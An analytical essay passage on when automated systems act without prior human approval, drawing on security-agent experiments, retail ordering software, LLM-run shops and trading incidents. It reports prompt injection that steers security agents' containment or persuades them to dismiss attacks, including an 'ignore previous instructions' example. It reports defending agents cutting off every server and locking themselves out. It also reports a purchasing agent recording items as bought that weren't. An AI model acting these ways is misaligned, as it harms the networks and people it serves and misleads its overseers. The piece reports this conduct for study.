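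Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported in May that the company had finished the repairs. Most internal configuration changes now go through Snapstone, a system that releases them gradually, monitors the results and automatically reverses a change if something goes wrong. If a new bot-detection file is unreadable, the software keeps the last good one. If it has no good file, it lets traffic through, which may admit some bots but keeps websites running. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

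The post doesn't mention new off switches, although Snapstone can handle settings like the one behind the December outage. Sending out an off switch gradually is safer, but it takes longer to stop a fault that has already spread. Cloudflare also built backup ways for staff to reach 18 essential services, and more than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026.

Temporary flood rules could hardly go through such a gradual process, because a 35-second attack might end before the first stage did. They have to rely on the threshold, the narrow fingerprint and the expiry for protection.

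An earlier incident shows that gradual release can also miss a fault. On 20 June 2024, Cloudflare took nearly three hours to roll out a new standing DDoS rule that people had written. The rule was part of a method meant to let through real visitors whom the software had mistaken for attackers. The first failure came 41 minutes after the rule had reached the whole network, when a request with an unusual mix of valid and invalid cookies (small files that identify a browser) sent a program into an endless loop (Cloudflare, 2024).

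Other software then made the problem worse by automatically moving traffic from overloaded servers to healthier ones, including the requests that triggered the bug. At the peak, up to 2.1% of web requests received an error. Staff identified the rule as the likely cause an hour and 42 minutes after the first failure and disabled it five minutes later.

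## Language-model agents that choose the containment

Cloudflare's software can decide what to block by comparing thousands of similar packets. An intrusion usually leaves fewer clues, and their meaning depends on the organisation. A large transfer at midnight may be a theft from one server and a scheduled backup from another. With a fixed detector, someone has to write that exception in advance, whereas a language model can read the backup schedule along with the logs and choose a response based on both.

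The model is usually slower than a rule, though, and may respond differently to the same alert on another day. It also reads text that attackers can write, such as file names and login messages. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that language models process commands and data as a single stream, so they have no principled way to tell an operator's instruction from a sentence planted in a log. Agents trained by trial and error, like Hammar and Stadler's, read counts of alerts instead of text and choose a containment quickly, but they typically need retraining for a network of a different size.

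### A model that can only make requests

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) separates the investigation from the decision to act. When a sensor raises an alert, a program called the dispatcher selects an agent for that type of alert. The agent is a language model with three files: instructions for the investigation, facts about the network, and a manifest that lists the actions it may request. It can search the logs a limited number of times but can't change anything. It must then submit a report in a fixed format, giving a target and a yes or no on whether the attack is confirmed.

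The dispatcher, which is ordinary code, carries out the request only if the report is complete and the manifest lists the action. The manifest is a small action envelope. Barbieri and colleagues also want the dispatcher to confirm that the target appears in the logs the agent read, but they performed this check only after the trials. Until the dispatcher performs it, a model could request a block on an address that appears nowhere in those logs, and the dispatcher would carry it out.

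The experiment consisted of 18 trials on a small simulated company network. The attacker, which imitated the group behind the 2021 Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack, DarkSide, scanned the network, spread between machines, contacted an outside control server and copied files. One agent looked for contact with the control server and the other for theft. Each agent ran three times with each of three models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2). The only action available to the agents was to block a network connection.

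In 13 of 18 trials, the agent blocked the attacker's server, and the attacker stole nothing and never got beyond the first machine. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files. The agent blocked the server 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, 45 seconds on average. Microsoft Defender took 128 seconds from alert to isolation at QNET, so a language model needn't be slower, although a small test network has much less data to search.

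Four of the five failures were format errors. In three, GPT-4o mini wrote an analysis in ordinary prose and never submitted a report. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight reports during its investigation but didn't include one in its final answer. The dispatcher ignores earlier reports because the model may have changed its conclusion since. In the fifth failure, GPT-4o mini submitted a valid report that didn't confirm an attack. GPT-5.2, the newest of the three models, succeeded in all six of its trials.

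Barbieri and colleagues argue that the distinction helps with repairs, since better instructions may fix a missing report but not a wrong judgement. The distinction made no difference during the attack, because all five failures left the attacker free to continue. A system could at least page a person when a report is rejected, but the trials had no such fallback.

Another 18 planned runs never reached the agent because the companies hosting the models had retired two of the model names and a third model did not accept one of the experiment's settings. Barbieri and colleagues reasonably exclude these runs from their results, but in a SOC that depended on a hosted model, the same failures would have left an alert without a response.

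Context helped in one trial, where an outside address was receiving the company's monitoring data on one port and the attacker's traffic on another. GPT-5.2 requested a block on only the second port, so the monitoring kept working. A rule that blocked the whole address would have cut off both.

Every trial contained a real attack, however, so they can't measure how often these agents would block something harmless on an ordinary day. Barbieri and colleagues also didn't test the agents on text planted by the attacker.

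### How often models contain the wrong target

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured both. Four models investigated simulated phishing attacks through logs, alerts and emails, and could isolate machines, block web domains and reset user accounts. Each model worked through 40 episodes, with 15 steps to finish each one while the attacker kept advancing. The fourth column below is the third divided by the second.

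| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of episodes with any | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also contained harmless targets, taking about four wrong actions for every ten right ones. Only 38–54% of containments came after the model had looked at trusted evidence about the target.

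Barnes credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more restraint because it investigated longer and made mistakes in fewer episodes. Most of that advantage comes from the 15 episodes in which it contained nothing. When it did act, it made a mistake about as often as DeepSeek 3.2, which acted in 12 more episodes. The scoring didn't penalise a model for letting an attack continue.

GPT-5.2 had the worst record in OpenSec and the best in PocketAgents, possibly because PocketAgents gave it a single action and a narrow question, while OpenSec gave it several actions and many possible targets. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Barnes's episodes also consist of logs, without real malware, and newer models may show more restraint.

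An attacker could steer the containment by planting text. Barnes counted an attack as a success when the model acted on a machine or domain that appeared only in the planted text, so the attacker had in effect chosen the target. Crude orders to ignore previous instructions succeeded in at most 7% of episodes, but text that fitted the investigation succeeded in 15–25%.

Attackers can also persuade a model not to act. In Canale's simulation, an attacker invented cover stories, such as a debugging session that engineers had supposedly authorised, and tried again whenever one failed. Within eight attempts, a small Gemini model dismissed 56% of the attacks it would otherwise have reported. The stronger Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after one attempt, and the figure was no higher after four.

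### Stopping an attack by cutting off every server

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, gave defending agents much more freedom. Their attacker, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to collect planted files called "flags" on a practice network of 30 machines. It took 20 of the 30 when there was no defender, and none when there was either a defending agent on every machine or a single agent with full control of them all.

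The defenders achieved this by blocking so much traffic that no server could be reached. The score counted only the attacker's flags, so an unusable network could still get a perfect score. In another run, an agent defending one web server blocked all traffic without first making an exception for itself, which locked it out. The attacker used the other nine web servers and took 18 flags.

A more realistic exercise, with about 20 machines, gave the defenders a 30-minute head start. Claude Opus 4.6 made the attacker about three times slower and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus, but it locked itself out and never replaced the stolen passwords. Because of these mistakes, the attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

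A short list of permitted actions prevents the most drastic of these mistakes. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026), a model chooses from six kinds of action, while fixed code writes the command and checks that the target has the right format. In a live test, the model proposed 41 actions, each 19 to 58 seconds after the alert. All required a person's approval, and the team carried out none.

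Of the 41 proposals, 36 were correct to suggest blocking the address of an attacker who was guessing passwords. One proposed stopping a program but gave the wrong kind of target, so the format check would have rejected it. The other four concerned an attacker using a valid account. The model proposed blocking the attacker's address when it should have proposed disabling the account, so the attacker could have logged in again from another address. The format check can't catch this mistake, because blocking an address is a permitted action and the address was real. The permitted actions also include deleting a file, which may be impossible to reverse.

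Protecting the model from planted instructions takes time too. Koutidis and colleagues added a commercial-style screening layer that uses further model calls to check inputs and outputs. It raised the share of malicious inputs caught from 25% to 94.5%, but the median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Putting a small, fast model in front reduced the median to 0.18 seconds, but the share caught fell to 58%. They recommend running the system with a person's approval or a delay.

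### What companies have deployed

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that only five of 35 defensive systems in the research literature ran from start to finish without human approval, compared with 39 of 47 offensive systems. One of the five works on threat intelligence, so fewer than five may act to contain attacks. The survey attributes the difference more to caution about disrupting operations than to a lack of ability.

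Practitioners disagree about how much caution is necessary. One analyst quoted in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) considered automated actions too risky. Another thought delay was the greater risk, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The employee could lose a day of work in the meantime.

The survey covers research systems, but vendors have since announced commercial products. In February 2026, Sevii (2026) announced a product that it says responds to attacks on user accounts without human intervention. In July, Blackpoint Cyber (2026) released an agent that protects Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. The company says the agent contains attacks in under two minutes on average and in as little as 21 seconds.

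According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, when the agent's confidence passes a threshold, it suspends the account, forces a password reset and ends active sessions; otherwise, it sends the case to an analyst. Blackpoint describes a machine-learning filter but doesn't say that a language model makes the decision. The agent "logs its full reasoning", which might come from a language model or from a program that explains a simpler detector's score.

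Blackpoint has published no measurements to support its figures. The company doesn't say when it starts timing or how often the agent suspends the wrong account. It ran the agent alongside analysts until the two consistently agreed. This is a sensible test, but an agent that agrees with analysts will also repeat their mistakes. The company's two announcements, published on the same day, describe the training data differently. One mentions thousands of breaches and millions of accounts, and the other mentions hundreds of breaches and nearly a million accounts.

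Other companies still leave the decision to people. The consultancy BDO uses AI agents to speed up investigations in its managed security service, but its *Advancing AI Powered SecOps* states that analysts keep control of the response. The survey's finding therefore still seems broadly right, except for products that take a few reversible actions against one kind of target. Dotterrer and colleagues think agents that defend whole networks need more fundamental progress, partly because the agents train in environments that give them a much clearer view than a real network does.

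### A quick hold followed by a slower decision

An organisation can use both a fast detector and a careful model. The detector could place a brief hold on a laptop, for instance by blocking its connections to other company machines for five minutes. A model or an analyst would then investigate and either extend the hold or release the laptop. *Self-Healing by design* (2026) compares this to fast and slow thinking in people: local rules react at once, while a security operations centre reasons more slowly from combined data.

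The threshold for acting at once, F / (F + G), also applies to the hold. If holding a healthy machine costs c dollars a minute, an attacker does d dollars of damage a minute, and the slower decision takes T minutes, then F is c × T and G is d × T. T cancels out, so the hold is worthwhile when:

p > c / (c + d)

If a workstation costs $5 a minute to hold and an attacker does $1,000 of damage a minute, the threshold is about 0.5%. The threshold is 67% for the login server, which costs $2,000 a minute to hold. A quick hold therefore suits workstations much better than servers that everyone needs. A slower model doesn't change the threshold, but it makes each mistake more expensive. Fixed costs and sudden jumps in damage would shift these thresholds.

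The time a model needs varies widely. The agents in PocketAgents averaged 45 seconds, but the planner in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) took about 20 minutes to produce a five-step response. A five-minute hold on a machine would expire long before that planner finished, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the machine then goes back online.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. Defender and Cloudflare both apply quick restrictions that expire, which shows the first step is practical. PocketAgents tested an investigation that led to a block, but nothing restricted the attacker while the model worked. In Canale's simulation, containment based on a model's verdicts cut human reviews from 76 a day to 6, but it reached about half as many attacks. Canale didn't try a temporary hold while people reviewed the rest.

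The same simulation provides the best evidence on how to limit the model's power to release machines, since releasing one is much like dismissing an alert. Canale added a fixed policy that sent the riskiest alerts to analysts without asking the model. Across three simulated networks, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model concluded, and Gemini 4's verdicts hid none of the other 25. On three new networks, they hid 4 of 23. A similar rule for held machines would let the model release the low-risk ones and leave the rest to a person.

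The policy shouldn't rely on the model's self-reported confidence. Canale's specially trained small models output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so a threshold of 0.9 filtered out nothing.

Releasing a machine safely also requires finding everything the attacker left on it. *SecRespond* (2026) gave agents a copy of a compromised machine's disk along with its security alerts. The agents found the problems the alerts pointed to but struggled to search further and complete the clean-up. A model with the same weakness could put a machine back online with a second back door still in place. The attacker would see the connection return and know that any false explanation planted in the logs had worked.

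## Store ordering systems and the managers who override them

Twenty years ago, shops were already letting software order stock without anyone's approval. RetailWire (2006) reported that dm-drogerie markt, a European chain with 1,700 drugstores, had automated nearly all its orders. Few such orders are urgent, and the main reason people can't approve them all is that there are so many.

### How the software decides

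Automatic replenishment software repeatedly forecasts demand for every product in every shop, mostly from past sales. Each time, it compares the product's current stock, including anything already on its way, with a level called the reorder point, and places an order if the stock has fallen to that level.

Reorder point = expected demand during the delivery time + safety stock

Suppose a shop sells an average of 20 cartons of oat milk a day and a delivery takes three days, so it expects to sell 60 cartons while it waits. If the shop reordered at exactly 60, it would run out before about half of its deliveries, so it also keeps a safety stock. Daily sales have a standard deviation of 6 cartons, which over three independent days comes to 6 × √3, or about 10.4. To limit the risk of running out to 5%, the shop multiplies this by 1.645, a figure from the normal distribution, and gets a safety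 stock of 17. The reorder point is therefore 77. If the shop has 50 cartons on the shelf and 24 on a lorry, its total of 74 is below the reorder point, so the software orders more.

The acceptable risk of running out of stock depends on the costs. In the simplest version of the problem, a store should hold enough stock to cover demand with probability m / (m + h), where m is the profit lost on a missed sale and h is the cost of an unsold carton. If m is $1.90 and h is $0.10, that probability is 95%. The threshold for isolating a computer has the same form, because both decisions weigh the loss from acting needlessly against the loss from failing to act.

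Store ordering systems don't work if the stock count is wrong. If the computer lists 90 cartons but the shelf is empty, sales stop, the recorded stock stays at 90 and the software never reorders. Accurate counting is also harder than it seems. Starbucks scrapped an AI inventory tool after rolling it out nationally, according to *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* (Stanciuc, 2026).

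### Two million decisions a day

A chain with 100 shops and 20,000 products makes 2 million ordering decisions a day, counting decisions to order nothing. Reviewing each one for ten seconds, barely enough time to read the product's name and two numbers, would take about 5,600 hours, or the full working day of about 700 people.

People do review orders on a smaller scale. *Understanding Supply Chain Replenishment Decisions* describes a retailer where 60 managers, who could override an automatic system, made over 300,000 decisions in several months. That is about 5,000 decisions per manager, which would take each of them about 14 hours at ten seconds a decision. The imaginary chain would produce the same number of decisions in under four hours.

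Ordering software offers versions of both prior approval and a veto window. In an example from Oracle's *Store Orders*, the software drafts an order for milk and eggs and sends it to the store manager, who can enter different quantities. Zonal's *Suggested Ordering (Manual and Automated)* describes a system that sends an order automatically only if nobody has sent one for that delivery, so a manager who forgets still gets a delivery. The cut-off in its example is 3 p.m. two days before the delivery, which gives the manager plenty of time to step in.

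### The last units in a flash sale

Some inventory decisions must be made within seconds. Suppose an online shop has 50 pairs of headphones at half price and 400 people try to buy them in the first ten seconds. The software must reserve a pair as each customer pays. If it waited a minute for approval, the shop could sell the same pair several times and then have to cancel orders and refund customers.

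Choosing the warehouse that will ship the headphones is less urgent. *IKEA* (2024), a study of how to assign online orders to fulfilment centres, covers assigning them both individually and in batches. Waiting for a batch lets the software keep the last sofa in one warehouse for a customer who lives nearby. The shop can still promise the customer a sofa immediately. Trans.INFO's *Online retailers should commit their inventory when the order is placed* recommends doing so for orders with a later delivery date. Apart from pricing, few retail decisions are as urgent as reserving the last unit.

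### Do overrides help?

Most orders can wait, so retailers can let store managers change them, and researchers can measure whether the changes help. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. The managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter days.

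The managers placed orders earlier than the software recommended. Its recommendations did not account for the cost of handling goods inside the store, and deliveries are easier to unpack on quiet days. They also left out the extra sales that come from keeping shelves better stocked. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers were improving on the system, although they inferred this from ordering patterns and did not run an experiment.

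An experiment at a car-parts retailer had the opposite result. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested decisions about which parts to remove from which stores. Software recommended removals, and merchants, the employees who decide what the chain stocks, could overrule it and keep a part on sale. For each of 4,397 parts, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest.

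The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They increased profits on parts whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining parts, probably because the software has little sales history to use for a new part, while an old part's history already contains most of what a merchant knows.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment, also at a spare-parts chain, in which merchants could change the demand forecast before the software calculated the stock as usual. Profits were 4.92% higher than with automation alone. Perhaps merchants are better at predicting demand than at deciding how much to stock from a forecast, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

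Results varied widely across the 17,476 products. The 20% of products with the highest gross margins produced 97% of the net gain, while the merchants' changes reduced profits in three of the four lowest-margin tenths. The merchants cut the squared forecast error by about 60% for growing products but hardly changed it for established ones. They did not concentrate on the products where they helped most, though. Kesavan and colleagues found that merchants overrode the system on 82% of high-margin established products and 79% of low-margin ones.

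Managers at other retailers also override their software too often. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues describe another study of a car-parts retailer, where managers overrode 48% of the software's stocking recommendations in one product category. Roughly four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. In another 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation they might have improved.

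Some of those overrides had little to do with predicting sales. When managers overrode the software, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for company-owned stores and 37% of the time for independently owned stores, because the independent owners wanted to tie up less cash and the managers gave way. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), which reports a separate field experiment, found that store managers kept postponing orders the software recommended and rushing to place orders it had not recommended.

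### Choosing which orders a person sees

A store manager may have information that never reaches the software, such as that a new display stand has halved the shelf space for crisps, that two of Friday's shelf stackers are on holiday, or that there is a football match nearby on Saturday. Zonal mentions a site that sells an average of one bottle of expensive wine a week but keeps six in case a business party comes in. Ordering from a sales forecast would let that stock run down.

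Exception-based review is meant to direct the manager's attention to such cases. The software places routine orders and holds unusual ones for a person to review. If it held back one decision in a thousand, each manager in the imaginary chain would see 20 a day, and spending two minutes on each would take 40 minutes.

The field studies suggest holding back orders for new products, products with high margins, and products with volatile demand, where Choi and colleagues also found that managers added value. A retailer might also discourage small adjustments. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 study of four supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues, in which small changes to forecasts tended to make them less accurate and large ones tended to improve them. People probably make large changes when they have learned something and small ones out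 of habit.

If the software has no record of Saturday's match, its beer order looks ordinary and the filter does not send it to a manager. Managers therefore also need a way to report the match themselves, for example by raising the forecast for that day, as the merchants did in the 2025 experiment.

Retailers can also build the managers' reasons for overriding orders into the software. Van Donselaar and colleagues developed a method that learned from supermarket managers' changes and adjusted the automatic orders in the same way. It spread the unpacking work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. Managers have one less reason to override software that already moves orders to quiet days.

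### Language models in simulated shops

A language model can read a product description or a calendar, so it might supply some of this context without a manager. The evidence so far comes mostly from simulations. *AIM-Bench* (2025) tested models as inventory managers in five simulated settings and found that most had significant human-like biases. One was demand chasing, or ordering more just because the last period was busy.

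Baek and colleagues ran 1,320 simulated cases, 600 of which used real sales data from the clothing chain H&M. They scored each method by its profit as a percentage of the profit from meeting all demand with nothing left over. A conventional formula scored 44.5%, and the model Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 49.4%. The best method with Gemini gave it the formula's suggestion and let it change the order, which scored 53.8%.

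The model helped most when deliveries were unreliable. In a third of the cases, each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The formula kept counting lost orders as stock on its way and scored only 15%, while the model that could change the formula's suggestions scored 39%. When demand was steady and deliveries were reliable, the formula alone scored 80% and the model alone 65%, partly because the model treated random variation as a trend.

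The model's orders also changed little with costs. As relative costs changed and the target m / (m + h) rose from 50% to 95%, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% under the formula, but only from 74% to 76% under the model working alone. The model therefore had extra stock nearly as often when it was expensive to carry as when it was cheap.

In a classroom experiment, 69 people then played a computer game based on three of the H&M products.

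| Who suggested the order | Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Formula | 37.6% |
| Formula | Person | 46.6% |
| Formula | Model | 48.2% |
| Formula | Model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 46.4% |
| Formula and model | Person | 53.4% |

People with the final say did better than the model alone, and they stepped in at useful moments, such as when the model missed a lost order. But they managed one product at a time and looked at every order, which nobody could do for 20,000 products. Occasional guidance is closer to how a real manager would have to supervise, but in this game it did no better than the model alone. Baek and colleagues note that stronger models or a better way of giving guidance could change that result.

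### Ordering agents with real money

The online retailer JD.com has ordered stock using a specialised model that learned first from conventional ordering methods and then by trial and error. *ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day field experiment in September 2025 in which the model ordered some products for some distribution centres, while JD.com's existing software ordered the rest. By October the model managed 331 products, and the paper reports significant cost savings. The experiment did not count losses from running out of stock, because sales records don't show what customers would have bought. This omission matters because a model can always cut storage costs by ordering less.

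Tests of general-purpose language models have been smaller and odder. Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small office shop. According to the first version's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0 and should not order much more than about 30 of each product. These were only written instructions, and the shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into selling at a loss.

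According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company gave the agent no access to a payment system in the second phase, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. The agent could ignore an instruction, but it could not bypass this restriction. Anthropic also made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was one of the most useful changes.

A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, had to approve financial decisions. It turned down over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model, in which case the second agent's approval was not much of a check.

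Andon Labs later gave an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, a $21,000 budget to run a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that it also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove or oven. The baristas could do little about the orders except put the strangest purchases in a "hall of shame".

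The budget capped the total loss but did not prevent cheap, pointless purchases. Ordinary replenishment software would have stopped many of these. Expected demand for canned tomatoes was zero, so their reorder point would have been zero. Andon Labs blames the model's limited memory, since Mona lost track of old orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could process at one time. A reorder calculation needs a record of what is already on its way, which a simple database can keep.

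Too many requests at once can overwhelm these agents as well as people. Before a conference in early June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune sent requests to another Andon Labs agent, which was buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the agent, handling dozens of requests at once, lost several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived barely in time.

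A retailer could avoid this by running the model separately for each product and giving it the stock records each time, as Baek and colleagues did. For the imaginary chain, that would mean 2 million runs a day, and the cost could determine whether the method is practical. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's daily revenue on many days, although that revenue was low because the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days.

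## Pricing and trading systems that lost money within minutes

Mona wasted money on 6,000 napkins, but the café still had them. A program that offers goods or shares at a bad price can lose far more, because buyers accept within seconds and then own what they bought. In three incidents between 2010 and 2014, automated sellers or traders did this before their supervisors could react. All three involved older, rule-based systems without language models. Two of the systems traded on financial markets, where "inventory" means the shares or contracts a trader holds.

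### Goods for a penny

Between 7 and 8 p.m. on 12 December 2014, many independent sellers' goods on Amazon's UK site went on sale for as little as a penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) identified the cause as RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts sellers' prices to keep them competitive and that its makers advertised as "risk free and safe in every way".

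The pricing tool got into a self-reinforcing loop, according to Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014). In a simple version of such a loop, two shops sell the same toy for £20, and each has a program that undercuts the other by 10%. The first shop drops to £18, the second to £16.20, and in fewer than 75 cuts the toy costs a penny. A minimum price would stop this, so the goods actually priced at a penny either had no minimum or the tool ignored it. Limiting the size of each cut would not help the two shops, since no cut exceeds 10%, so the program would have to compare each new price with the price that morning.

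Martin Le Corre, who sells toys and games, learned from a competitor's phone call that all his listings were priced at a penny. By the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders and feared losing more than £100,000, according to PYMNTS's *UK Amazon Glitch Prices Thousands Of Items At One Penny*.

Amazon said it cancelled the "vast majority" of the purchases, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014). Those orders did little lasting harm because the goods were still in a warehouse. Restoring the prices took a few more hours, the head of RepricerExpress told Bold (2014). But EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* reported that sellers whose goods had already shipped had to honour the sales. One video-game shop had sent out £10,990.78 worth of goods. Cancelling an order after dispatch doesn't bring the goods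 back, so the seller has to rely on the customer to return them.

Amazon's own warehouses made the losses worse for some sellers. In LondonLovesBusiness' *Nightmare before Christmas for Amazon sellers*, Judith Blackford, who sells fancy dress, said she had asked Amazon to cancel her orders but it was still sending them out and charging her fees. She put her loss at about £20,000.

Neither the price cuts nor the shipping had to happen so fast. A shop that matches a rival's price ten minutes late loses a few sales at most, and a parcel ordered on Friday night can usually wait until someone has checked it. If the warehouses had held every order priced far below normal, sellers would have had several hours to cancel those orders before shipping made the mistake permanent.

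### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes on 6 May 2010. The futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the share regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and wrote a joint report. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes much of that report and analyses the trading records behind it.

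At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so selling the contracts protected the company against a fall in the shares it owned. Each minute, the program was set to sell a number equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

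High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. These firms try to keep their inventory small because they lose money on whatever they hold when the price falls, so they sold the contracts on, often to one another. According to the regulators' report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds shortly before the low point, about half of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

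All this passing around counted as volume. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so a program that sells a fixed 9% of volume would sell nearly eight times as fast. The rule relies on heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers, but by 2:45:28 the outstanding buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes.

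At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the CME Group exchange that runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. The software is meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on CME's behalf that trading reopened at 1,056.75 points and that the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

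CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events* (2010) credits the five-second pause with the recovery. CME has an interest in praising its own software, but the timing supports its claim. The market began to recover when the fund company's program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts, so the recovery did not depend on the program finishing. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, but it gave buyers time to place orders before faster traders could get in ahead of them. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses for this reason. They conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by rushing to take the last contracts available at each price.

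The pause covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling, partly because of small investors' stop-loss orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Exchanges could later cancel those trades because they were entries in the exchanges' own records. Even so, someone who had bought at a low price and already resold could lose money when the purchase was cancelled. CME Group asked for uniform rules, set in advance, on which trades exchanges would cancel.

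The fund company could have avoided most of this by setting a minimum price in its program. Its staff also had 13 minutes to stop the program before the exchange's software intervened.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its systems bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

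Knight Capital's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

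In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to start. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had almost an hour and a half to intervene before the market opened at 9:30, far longer than in any of the security cases, but nobody knew there was a problem.

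When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter, so it kept sending orders for purchases and sales it had already completed. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

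Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening. The account that held it had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average rate, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second. The monitoring screen showed positions but not limits, so anyone watching had to remember the limits. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

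Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router kept running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well, because the fault was in the old version. Going back to the last version is normally a sensible repair, and it ended Cloudflare's outage in November 2025.

Disconnecting the router would have been much safer than repairing it. Suppose ten minutes without the router would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business if nothing was wrong. The fault cost an average of about $10 million a minute, or $100 million in ten minutes. By the formula F / (F + G), Knight should have disconnected the router if the chance of a serious fault was above about 1%, and the position on the screen was evidence of a much higher chance. But its staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a system,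 which the SEC counted among the firm's failures.

### Limits checked before each order

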